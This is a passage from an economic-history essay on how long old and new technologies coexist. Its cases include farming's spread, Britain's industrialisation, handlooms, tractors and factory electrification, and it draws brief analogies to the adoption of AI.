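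A small change in the learning rate would have had a large effect on ancestry. At rates above 0.3% a year, farmer ancestry fell below half across most of the simulated landscape, although farming spread at almost the same speed. The effect of each conversion grows with every generation, because a forager who converts at the frontier has children who farm, multiply and move with the frontier. Continuity of ancestry is therefore weak evidence that farming spread mainly by learning. Farming spread within Southwest Asia without a large change in ancestry, for example, and many researchers have concluded that it spread there more by learning than by migration. LaPolice and colleagues show that migration with a modest amount of learning could have had the same result.

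Contact between farmers and foragers also increased over time. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared six scenarios with 67 high-quality genomes from the route between Anatolia and Central Europe. In the best-supported scenario, which had a probability of 77%, mixing rose locally after farmers arrived. The rise lasted about 1,750 years on average, but this figure is only a rough guide because the range is 50 to 3,400 years. They also estimated that farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers and that competition was limited along the northern part of the route, which would have allowed the two groups to live near each other for a long time.

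Southern Africa differed from Europe. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* concludes that adoption was the main process there, with domestic animals spreading south from Namibia after about 280 BC.

If farming spread through Europe mainly by migration, the European figures, such as 341 years in Iberia and 735 in Denmark, are a poor basis for predicting how quickly existing people will adopt a new technology. Farmers could replace foragers only as fast as they had children and moved, while workers and firms can adopt AI as a tool without waiting for a new population to grow up. In Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' equations, multiplying all the yearly rates by ten would divide every duration by ten.

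The Rhine–Meuse wetlands are a closer parallel for adoption, because people there added farming to what they already did and kept the old methods as long as those fed them well. The Danish frontier shows that people can know about a new way of producing for a thousand years without adopting it. Replacement would become the better analogy if AI systems ran their own businesses, reinvested the proceeds and competed with human-run firms for land, energy and customers. The length of the overlap would then depend mainly on how fast those businesses grew, and much less on people's willingness to change how they worked.

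## Britain's move from a land-based to an industrial economy, 1600–1900

As Britain industrialised, farm workers' children became miners, weavers and clerks. No incoming population displaced an older one, and farming went on growing beside the new industries. Britain was the first country to make this change, and historians can use its wage records, wills, parish registers and censuses to follow the overlap between farming and industry in far more detail than archaeologists can follow the spread of farming.

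In the older economy, almost everything people used depended on land. Fields fed the workers and draught animals that supplied most of the power, and woodland supplied most of the fuel. Since the amount of land was fixed, population growth left less of it for each person. Coal relaxed that limit because a mine takes up very little land for the energy it yields.

### Work, energy and output

*How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) estimates farming's share of male workers in England and Wales. The estimates for 1600 to 1800 rest on over a million wills and probate inventories (lists of a dead person's goods). Farmers were 20 times more likely than labourers to leave such documents, so the historian Sebastian Keibek corrected the bias using baptism registers, which cover all social groups. *When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor,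 2025) gives corresponding figures for the secondary sector, which includes everyone who makes a physical product, from village blacksmiths to factory hands.

The table shows these shares alongside coal's share of energy use. The energy figures come from estimates by the historian Tony Wrigley, reproduced in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025).

| Approximate date | Men in agriculture | Men in the secondary sector | Coal's share of energy |
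|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | no estimate | no estimate | 11% |
| 1600 | 64% | 30% | no estimate |
| 1700 | 47% | 43% | 50% |
| 1750–1761 | 43% | little changed | 61% |
| 1800–1820 | 42% | little changed | 79% |
| 1850 | 28% | little changed | 92% |
| 1911 | 11% | little changed | no estimate |

Industry's share of male workers had stopped growing two generations before the Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date to about 1750–1850. Shaw-Taylor (2026) argues in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* that seventeenth-century manufacturers could produce more only by taking on more people to work by hand. Machines later let output grow without a larger share of the workforce. The men who left farming in the nineteenth century went mainly into services, according to Shaw-Taylor.

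Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2013) estimate in *When did Britain industrialise?* that agriculture employed 37% of the labour force by 1759 and industry 34%. Their figures include women, whose occupations appear much less often in early records than men's. Both sets of estimates show well under half of the workforce in farming before the first cotton factories opened.

Britain's land-based economy kept growing even as its share of the whole economy fell. Agriculture employed 1.7 times as many people in 1851 as in 1600. Energy from muscle, wood, wind and water rose from 58 to 146 petajoules a year between 1560 and 1850, even though firewood nearly disappeared. Coal use grew about 245-fold over the same period. Unlike foragers, who lost their land to farmers, British farmers gained customers as industry grew.

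Total output accelerated much later than coal use or industrial employment. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *English Economic Growth*, estimate that income per head grew 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, a rate at which it would double in about 350 years. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, a British Academy lecture, estimates 0.31% a year for 1700–1760, when total output grew 0.69% a year, fast enough to double in a century. The next table continues the record with figures from Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

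| Period | Growth of total output per year | Doubling time of output | Growth of output per worker per year | Growth of real wages per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2% | 58 years | 0.43% | 0.30% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 43 years | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3% | 30 years | 0.92% | 1.01% |

Before 1830, most of the growth in output came from a growing workforce. At 0.31% a year, output per worker would rise only about 13% over a 40-year working life. Between 1860 and 1900, it grew about 1% a year, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009).

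### What wages and population reveal about productivity

Bouscasse and colleagues looked for the start of productivity growth in two series that are unusually good for such a long period, the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. The simplest version of their model is

log of wages = constant + log of productivity − α × log of the number of workers

where α measures how steeply wages fall as more people work the same land. To estimate it, they used the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348 and killed about a third of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, when a new law tried to hold wages at their old level. The result was an α of 0.70. With unchanged productivity, 10% more workers would therefore lower wages by about 6.5%.

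Once α is known, changes in productivity can be estimated from the changes in wages that population does not explain. Between 1300 and 1450, the population halved and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This implies that productivity had not grown, since growth would have raised wages for the same number of people. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population rose together, which in the model is possible only if productivity rose.

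The most likely start date for productivity growth is 1600, but in the simple version of the model there is a 41% chance that growth began in 1640 or later and a 27% chance that it began in 1680 or later. The timing matters because some economists trace modern growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and, in their view, made property more secure.

The size of the later acceleration depends on what the model includes.

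| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land's importance can fall after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, which also uses land rents and the stock of capital. If production had depended on land as much as before, the rapid growth of population and capital after 1760 would have made land scarce and pushed up rents steeply. Because rents rose only modestly, the model implies that land's importance fell by almost half. A 1% increase in land would have raised output by about 0.54% before 1760 and by about 0.29% in 1860.

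The change made it much easier for the economy to grow. With the earlier figure, doubling both workers and capital on the same land would raise output by 38%. With the later figure, it would raise output by 64%. Output growth accelerates in both the second and third versions, but in the third, about two-thirds of what looks like productivity growth after 1810 in the second comes from escaping the shortage of land.

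Bouscasse and colleagues credit the steam engine with this escape, which is a weaker part of their account. Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Coal already supplied 79% of energy by 1800, so most of it must have been burned for heat rather than in engines. Coal had also overtaken wood as an energy source by the 1650s, yet the model holds land's importance constant until the 1760s. If coal was already making land less important in the seventeenth century, some of that change would wrongly appear as productivity growth in the model's estimates.

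The method also assumes that competition between employers kept wages in line with what workers produced. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay, the resulting wage increases would appear in the estimates as productivity growth. When Bouscasse and colleagues allowed for evidence that people worked more days a year, their preferred estimates of productivity growth rose to 3% a decade for 1600–1800 and 6% afterwards, but the starting date did not change.

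Their results conflict with those of the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark conceded that the swings in his series implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the preindustrial economy, unless they were measurement error. Allen separately estimated that English farming was 162% more productive in 1850 than in 1500, which also makes Clark's result hard to accept.

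The finding of no productivity growth before 1600 is easier to reconcile with the rising incomes that Broadberry and colleagues report, because income per head can rise without productivity growth if a plague leaves more land for each survivor. Broadberry and colleagues find some of the fastest growth during the Black Death. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found no underlying growth in output per person before the 1660s, then one acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and another after it.

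### Fast-growing industries in a slow economy

Historians once thought the whole economy had taken off with the cotton mills. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised such figures sharply downwards in work published between 1982 and 1992. Crafts calculated that their revised series implies growth of 0.38% a year between 1780 and 1830. Broadberry and colleagues later estimated 0.31% a year for 1800–1830. Over those 30 years, output per worker would have risen 47% at the old rate, compared with 10% at the newest.

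*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* points out that estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed. Since the revised estimates show slower growth up to that point, Britain must have been richer in the eighteenth century than Deane and Cole believed. Some of the growth they placed in the Industrial Revolution had happened earlier.

The famous inventions had little effect on the economy as a whole because they changed only a small part of it. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together provided just 13.4% of jobs. Most other industrial workers were in traditional trades, and new technology had barely affected farming or most services apart from transport.

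An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a group of new industries starts with 3% of output and grows 5% a year, while everything else grows 1% a year. Total growth is then

0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.12%.

The new industries double their output every 14 years, but after 30 years they still make up only 9% of the economy, and total growth has risen to just 1.36%. After 60 years they make up 24%, and total growth is almost 2%. They overtake the rest of the economy after about 90 years. A historian with only the national total would see growth accelerate gradually, with no obvious starting date.

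British industry was also concentrated in a few places. In 1813–1820, agriculture employed over 70% of men in some areas and under 5% in others, with the lowest shares in London and on the coalfields. Between 1761 and 1817, industry's share of male employment fell in most English and Welsh counties but rose in Lancashire, the West Riding of Yorkshire and the area around Birmingham. Norfolk had been the most industrial county in 1700, but its textile industry later collapsed. Old and new methods therefore coexisted partly because they were used in different counties.

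Shaw-Taylor's employment figures have reopened the question of how narrow the change was. If industry already employed 43% of men in 1701, the later rise in industrial output came less from additional workers and more from higher output per worker. Shaw-Taylor calculates that output per worker in manufacturing grew twice as fast during the Industrial Revolution as Crafts and Broadberry and colleagues had estimated, and infers that new technology was more widespread than they thought. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on estimates of women's work, and direct evidence of women's occupations in this period is scarce. It also applies only to manufacturing and does not challenge the finding that total output grew slowly.

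### Engels' pause

In the early decades of industrialisation, real wages rose more slowly than output per worker. Allen named this lag "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who in his 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%.

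Allen's explanation depends on a shortage of capital. Factories, machines and growing towns all needed investment, and employers could not easily use more labour instead. In Allen's model, if labour became 10% cheaper relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more labour per unit of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment had to come from profits and rents.

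Faster technical progress after 1800 made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and profits grew from a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose. By the middle of the century, the stock of capital had caught up with what the new technology required, and from then on wages grew with productivity.

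Allen tested this account by fitting the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860 and using it to predict the years between. The model reproduced the timing of the pause and the later recovery in wages. This is useful evidence for the mechanism, but the growth of output doesn't test it, because Allen chose the rates of technical progress to match that growth.

Bouscasse and colleagues instead emphasise population, which grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Productivity growth raised the demand for workers, but population growth held wages down as long as land remained a bottleneck. According to Crafts, the preindustrial economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages, but the population grew 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. In earlier times, the excess growth would have reduced real wages by about 25%. Real wages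 actually rose by 11.6%, which was poor by later standards but good by those of any earlier century.

The two explanations overlap. When Allen removed population growth from his model, the pause almost disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose quickly, so Allen concludes that population growth was necessary for the pause but could not have caused it alone. Bouscasse and colleagues can answer that land mattered much less to production by then, so extra workers did less to depress wages. However, they explain a slight fall in wages between 1730 and 1800, while Allen's pause is centred on 1800–1840.

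The pause may have been smaller than Allen thought. Crafts repeated Allen's calculation for output per worker and found a 39% rise rather than 46%. Using newer output figures and Allen's wage series, Crafts found that output per worker rose 44% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose 27%. The gap had nearly closed by 1850. Two other wage series show increases of 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would leave little or no pause, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

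Crafts also disputes at whose expense profits rose. The answer depends on which prices one uses to adjust wages. Workers spent their pay on food and other necessities, while the economy produced increasing amounts of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper and was often exported. Wages rose slowly relative to the cost of living. After 1800, however, they roughly kept pace with output per worker when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, which is the right adjustment for working out how national income was divided.

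| Share of national income, from Crafts | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 61% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Land | 22% | 18% | 15% | 9% |
| Capital | 17% | 26% | 24% | 31% |

In Crafts's figures, owners of capital gained mainly at the expense of landlords, whereas Allen's show labour's share of income falling to 44% by 1860. Crafts has the stronger case because Allen lacked the price series needed for the right comparison, and two other sets of estimates for the 1850s and 1860s put labour's share between 55% and 58%. Some groups, such as handloom weavers, still lost heavily, but these losses are not visible in the averages.

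### How long the overlap lasted

| Measure | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Coal supplies 11% (1560) | Coal supplies 92% (1850) | 290 years |
| Male employment | Agriculture and the secondary sector both employ over a quarter of men (by 1601) | Agriculture still employs 28% (1851) | At least 250 years |
| Productivity | Growth begins (about 1600) | Growth accelerates (about 1810) | About 210 years |
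| Machinery | Richard Arkwright and James Watt patent the water frame and an improved steam engine (1769) | Steam adds most to growth (1850–1870) | 80–100 years |

Only the energy and employment figures measure overlap as defined here, a period when both ways of producing were active on a large scale. The other two measure how long the new regime took to affect growth. The employment figure is flawed because a weaver who worked by hand at home in 1650 counts as an industrial worker, although the work depended on muscle and wool, much as it had for centuries. The energy figure is a better guide to when the economy stopped depending on land, and it gives the longest overlap.

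The date when the new regime overtook the old depends on the measure even more than the length of their coexistence does. Coal supplied half of all energy by about 1700. Profits overtook land rents around 1780. Agriculture and the secondary sector employed similar numbers of men from about 1760 to 1820, after which agriculture fell behind. But if the new regime includes only textiles, metals and machine-making, it still employed far fewer people than farming in 1851.

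Most of the recent evidence favours a long transition. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues argue that modern growth built on centuries of rising income per head. Shaw-Taylor places the main shift of labour into industry between 1550 and 1700, and Bouscasse and colleagues describe 1600–1810 as a transition from stagnation to modern growth. Crafts also describes a gradual acceleration, but says it began later. Allen puts more weight on eighteenth-century inventions and their effects after 1800.

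Yang and Zhu (2013) argue for a sharp break around 1820 in *Modernization of Agriculture and Long-Term Growth*. In their model, industry cannot raise incomes for long while farmers use only land and labour, because most people must stay on farms to grow enough food. As industry improves, its products become cheaper, until farmers find machinery worth buying. Fewer people can then feed the rest, and growth accelerates. Old and new farming coexist during the change because the price of industrial goods settles at a level where both methods pay equally well.

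Several English data series change course at about the time the model predicts. The price of industrial goods relative to farm goods fell for more than a century and levelled off in the 1820s, just as farmers began to buy machines and, in Yang and Zhu's data, output per head began its sustained rise. But the model fits the earlier period badly, because farming's share of male workers had already fallen from 64% to 47% during the seventeenth century, without machinery. The smaller share could still feed the country. When harvests failed in the 1690s, famine killed about a tenth of the population in Scotland and France, but apparently nobody in England.

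## Why old methods survived: handlooms, farm horses and factory steam

Britain's long overlap was made up of many smaller ones, each in a single trade where a new machine replaced an old method. Economists have used records of prices, pay and equipment from some such changes to work out why people kept using an old method when a better one was on sale. The best-documented cases include the replacement of handlooms in British cotton weaving, horses on American farms and steam engines in American factories.

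### Handlooms and power looms in British cotton

To make cotton cloth, workers spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn. Machines transformed spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours in about 1780 and 300 in about 1795. Cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, most of whom worked at home on handlooms. Machine spinning therefore expanded handloom weaving. By some accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

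Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but manufacturers bought few for the next 25 years. The table combines Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for employment, looms and average pay. A dash marks a missing figure. There were 12 pence in a shilling.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weavers in factories | Power looms | Handloom weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | very few | – | – |
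| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – | 240 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence |
| 1830–1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – | 75 pence |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | at least 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – | – |

The loom counts are rough. An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook puts the number of steam looms in Great Britain at no fewer than 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 14,150 for 1820.

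Weavers' pay began to collapse before the power loom could have caused it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history of the period, points out that weavers were already in distress in 1813, when the power loom was in its infancy. There were then about 88 handloom weavers for every power loom. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the fall to the power loom, but there were still 17 handloom weavers per power loom in 1820, after pay had fallen by 59%. Pay probably fell in large part because the trade was easy to enter. Weaving was quick to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as their pay fell.

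Handloom weavers' low pay in turn held back the power loom. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was roughly as fast as a handloom. If a factory worker on the average wage of about 120 pence a week tended one such loom, replacing a handloom weaver in 1806 would have saved 120 pence a week in wages, which the manufacturer could have put towards the loom, the building and the steam engine. In 1820, it would have added 21 pence to the weekly wage bill. The power loom had to improve a great deal just to keep up with the falling cost of handloom weaving.

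By the mid-1820s, a power loom could weave up to seven and a half times as much as a handloom. At that speed, a factory paid about 16 pence in wages for the cloth that a handloom weaver made in a week. No weaver could live on 16 pence a week, so lower pay could no longer keep handlooms competitive where both methods made the same cloth.

Early power looms suited plain, coarse cotton best. Their jerky motion tended to break fine yarn, and complicated patterns needed frequent adjustments, so handloom weavers kept the trade in fine and patterned cloth for longer. They also provided spare capacity. According to the local history website Cottontown, manufacturers with power looms still gave work to handloom weavers but laid them off first when trade was bad. This suited the manufacturers because idle power looms tied up their capital, while weavers bore the cost of idle handlooms. In 1820, a weaving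 family near Colne in Lancashire earned about 23 shillings a week and spent more than five on loom repairs, rent and similar costs.

The historian David Landes thought many weavers stayed at their handlooms because they valued their independence more than the better pay in factories. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but emphasise the lack of other work. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, too few for most weavers to move into. Many weavers made up for lower rates by working longer, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day by the 1830s, which put more cloth on the market.

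Once the number of handloom weavers began to decline, it fell fast, from 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 in 1847, while cotton factories added 90,000 jobs. Power looms had overtaken handlooms in output well before 1847. There were 100,000 power looms in 1833, and even if each wove only three times as much as a handloom, together they could make more cloth than all the handloom weavers, who still outnumbered factory weavers by almost three to one.

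### Horses and tractors on American farms

Most tractors available to American farmers in 1920 could plough, harrow and drive stationary machines through a belt. They could not weed between rows of growing crops, so most buyers kept horses as well. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces the replacement of horses through farm censuses and government surveys.

| Year | Farms with tractors | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
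|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–1960 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. The number of tractors rose to about 1 million by 1929 and over 4.5 million by 1960.

As in Britain, the date when the new technology overtook the old depends on the measure. By the mid-1920s, tractors made up 70% to 85% of the new power farmers acquired in a typical year. Sometime in the 1930s, they began to supply more than half of all pulling power. But farms with tractors did not outnumber farms with horses or mules until the early 1950s. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept draught animals.

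Tractor manufacturers gradually removed the technical reasons for keeping horses. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could work between rows of crops and power the equipment it towed. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. According to Olmstead and Rhode, most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

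The real price of a grown horse also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed, the main expense of keeping one, became cheaper too, partly because each horse that a tractor replaced freed about three acres of cropland. Farmers benefited even where tractors were rare. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South.

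Low horse prices encouraged farmers to keep using horses but discouraged breeders from raising new ones. Breeding loses money when a grown horse sells for less than it cost to rear, although the horse may still be worth its feed. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of a grown horse's price to its rearing cost reduced the number of foals, relative to the total stock, by about 7% to 9%.

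By about 1930, breeders were producing half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to maintain the number of horses and mules. The average age of these animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Breeders had largely given up on the horse by the mid-1920s, and farmers used up the remaining stock over the next three decades.

Many economists have concluded that farmers adopted tractors too slowly. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether prices, wages and tractor quality alone could explain the delay. In their model, farmers rent the most profitable combination of tractors, horses and land each year at market rates. No farmer lacks credit or information, or keeps horses out of habit.

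The cost that matters in the model is the cost of getting work done, rather than the price of a tractor. In simplified form,

cost of a unit of tractor work = (yearly cost of owning and running the tractor + driver's wages) / work done in the year.

The real price of an average tractor changed little after 1920, but a quality index that Manuelli and Seshadri built from the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 more than doubled. A better tractor reduces the cost of doing a given amount of work even if its price stays the same, so farmers had more reason to buy one in the 1940s than in the 1920s.

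Wages affected the choice between horses and tractors because horses needed more labour for the same work. Real farm wages stayed flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Low wages therefore favoured horses during the Depression, and rising wages made them expensive to use in the 1940s.

When Manuelli and Seshadri fed actual prices, wages and interest rates into their model, it closely reproduced the growth in the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. They then held one input at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Fixing tractor quality produced a severe shortfall, especially after 1940, while fixing horse prices changed almost nothing.

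These results are good evidence that slow adoption can be rational, but weaker evidence that the model has identified the right causes. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how easily tractors could replace horses from much of the same data that the model then reproduced. The model's predictions for farm employment and land prices are a better test, and they correlate with the actual figures at 0.73 and 0.67. The model also takes the improvement in tractors as given, so it does not explain why engineers needed decades to make one that could do all of a horse's work.

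Manuelli and Seshadri find that the purchase price of horses mattered little, and they present this as a disagreement with Olmstead and Rhode. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one, and Olmstead and Rhode's argument also covers feed, which cost much more.

The model's largest error also fits Olmstead and Rhode's account. The model predicts a much steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than occurred, perhaps because it assumes farmers can change their stock of horses immediately, while real farmers often kept the animals they had. In 1940, only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

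Olmstead and Rhode's statistics also support the emphasis on better tractors. Olmstead and Rhode attribute about 8% of the spread of tractors between 1920 and 1960 to larger farms and 22% to the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages. Most of the rest is a general trend over time, which includes improvements in quality and the spread of information. Both accounts are consistent with farmers having acted rationally.

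### Steam and electricity in American factories

American manufacturers could buy reliable electric motors from 1885, but for many years most saved little by switching to them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. The shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

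Manufacturers introduced electricity in three ways.

- **Line shaft drive** replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place.
- **Group drive** used several motors, each of which turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could switch off a group that was not in use.
- **Unit drive** gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

Energy savings gave a factory owner with a sound steam engine little reason to scrap it. Fuel or electricity for power usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of a factory's production costs, and group drive typically reduced coal use by 20% to 25%. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was only 0.75% of production costs.

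The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Machines driven by shafts had to stand in parallel rows. With unit drive, a motor on each machine, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. Cranes could move freely under the ceiling, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried heavy shafts. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were early adopters who probably had the most to gain, so the average improvement may have been smaller.

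To get the full gain, owners had to redesign the plant or sometimes build a new one. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, also required five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, which ran the same machines from a single motor, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

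Electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity accelerated decades after a factory first used an electric motor, in about 1883. Output per hour of work grew only 1.3% a year until 1919. Between 1919 and 1929, according to Devine's tables, output rose 64% with only 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work.

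David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) attributes this surge to a new kind of factory designed around electricity, which saved capital as well as labour. The timing supports this explanation, but other changes happened at the same time. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* also discusses the rise of large firms run by salaried managers, who coordinated the flow of materials more closely. Over five years in the 1920s, Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electricity made some of these improvements possible, but it is hard to say how much of the surge would have happened without it. Economists often cite the delay before the surge when they discuss how soon AI will raise productivity.

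Experience with the old method was another reason to keep old plants. In a 2007 model of the move to electricity, the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe assume that each plant becomes more productive as its staff learn to use its technology. A new plant has a better design, but its staff start with little of this knowledge.

Suppose a plant with a new design starts out 20% more productive than a plant with an old design did, and each year of experience adds 3%. After ten years, the old plant is 34% more productive than when it started, so the new plant begins about 11% behind it. If the old plant's productivity has stopped rising, the new one needs almost four years to catch up. Owners with a lot of experience can therefore reasonably keep running old plants after better designs appear, which slows the spread of the new technology.

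People can also invest in an old technology because they already own a lot of capital that works with it, as in earlier models that Manuelli and Seshadri describe. A factory full of shafts, for example, could get more use from a new belt than from a single electric motor.

### What keeps an old method in use

The main part of each replacement took about three decades, which is at the slow end of the usual range. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Arnulf Grübler's study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, and steam locomotives took 54. Whole economies change more slowly than single trades because their many replacements start at different dates, which helps explain Britain's 290-year overlap in energy.

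People who already own old equipment compare its running cost with the full cost of the new method. Suppose the old method costs $70 a year to run plus $40 a year for equipment, and the new method costs $50 to run plus $40 for equipment. Anyone starting from nothing will choose the new method, which costs $90 rather than $110. An owner whose old equipment still works will keep it, because the purchase price is already spent and running it costs only $70. The old method will last until the existing equipment wears out, even though nobody buys more.

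This delay is shorter if the old equipment wears out quickly or the new method becomes much cheaper. In the example, the owner would switch at once if the full cost of the new method fell below $70 or the running cost of the old one rose above $90. Rising farm wages in the 1940s pushed farmers towards switching, because horses needed so much labour.

When an old method depends mainly on labour, its running cost can fall as long as workers accept lower pay. Handloom weaving lasted longer because weavers did so. Better jobs elsewhere speed up the switch to the new method because workers leave instead of accepting less. A minimum wage for weavers would also have sped up the switch by making handloom cloth more expensive and encouraging manufacturers to buy power looms. But in the 1810s, when factories offered few jobs, a minimum wage could have left many weavers without work.

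An old method can survive in a few niches even when the new one is much better at everything else. A farmer who needed horses only to weed between rows still had to feed them all year, so using them for other work cost little extra. That one task could therefore keep horses in use for many other jobs as well. A more versatile design, such as the general-purpose tractor, speeds the transition by taking over the last jobs that justify the cost of the old method.

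Missing complementary investment, such as a new factory layout, causes less delay in a fast-growing industry, because firms there are building new plants anyway. Suppose all new plants use the new method, firms retire a fraction d of old capacity each year, and total capacity grows at a rate g. The old method's share of capacity then falls at the rate d + g, and the time it takes to fall from 100% to 10% is

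2.303 / (d + g).

If an industry grows 1% a year, and firms retire 4% of their old plants a year and build no more of that type, the old plants' share of capacity takes 46 years to fall from 100% to 10%. If the industry grows 6% a year, about as fast as American manufacturing capital grew between 1899 and 1919, it takes 23 years.

Firms can adopt a new technology faster if it fits into their existing plants, because they do not have to replace the buildings first. In American factories, however, the electric motors that were easiest to install drove the old line shafts, and these brought the smallest gains.

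## Whether countries that industrialised later changed faster

Countries that industrialised after Britain could buy machines that British and American engineers had already spent decades improving, so it seems natural that they would change faster. The economist Robert Lucas built this idea into a well-known model in 2000, in which countries that take off later grow faster while they catch up.

South Korea is the best example of a country that industrialised later and changed faster. Farming employed about 65% of its workers in 1960. By 2001 it employed 9.9%, according to World Bank figures in HistorySaid's *Korea Agriculture Employment 2000s*. In England and Wales, farming's share of male workers took about three centuries to fall by a similar amount.

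According to K-Developedia's *Rapid changes in industrial structure*, South Korea's mix of jobs in the early 1960s resembled Britain's in 1700, America's before 1880 and Japan's in the early twentieth century. By 1990, it resembled Britain's in 1890, America's in 1950 and Japan's in 1970. The change therefore took South Korea under 30 years, Japan at least 50, the United States at least 70 and Britain about 190. In 1997, the economist Jungho Yoo measured how long farming's share of jobs took to fall from 50% to 20%, and also found that countries that industrialised early took much longer.

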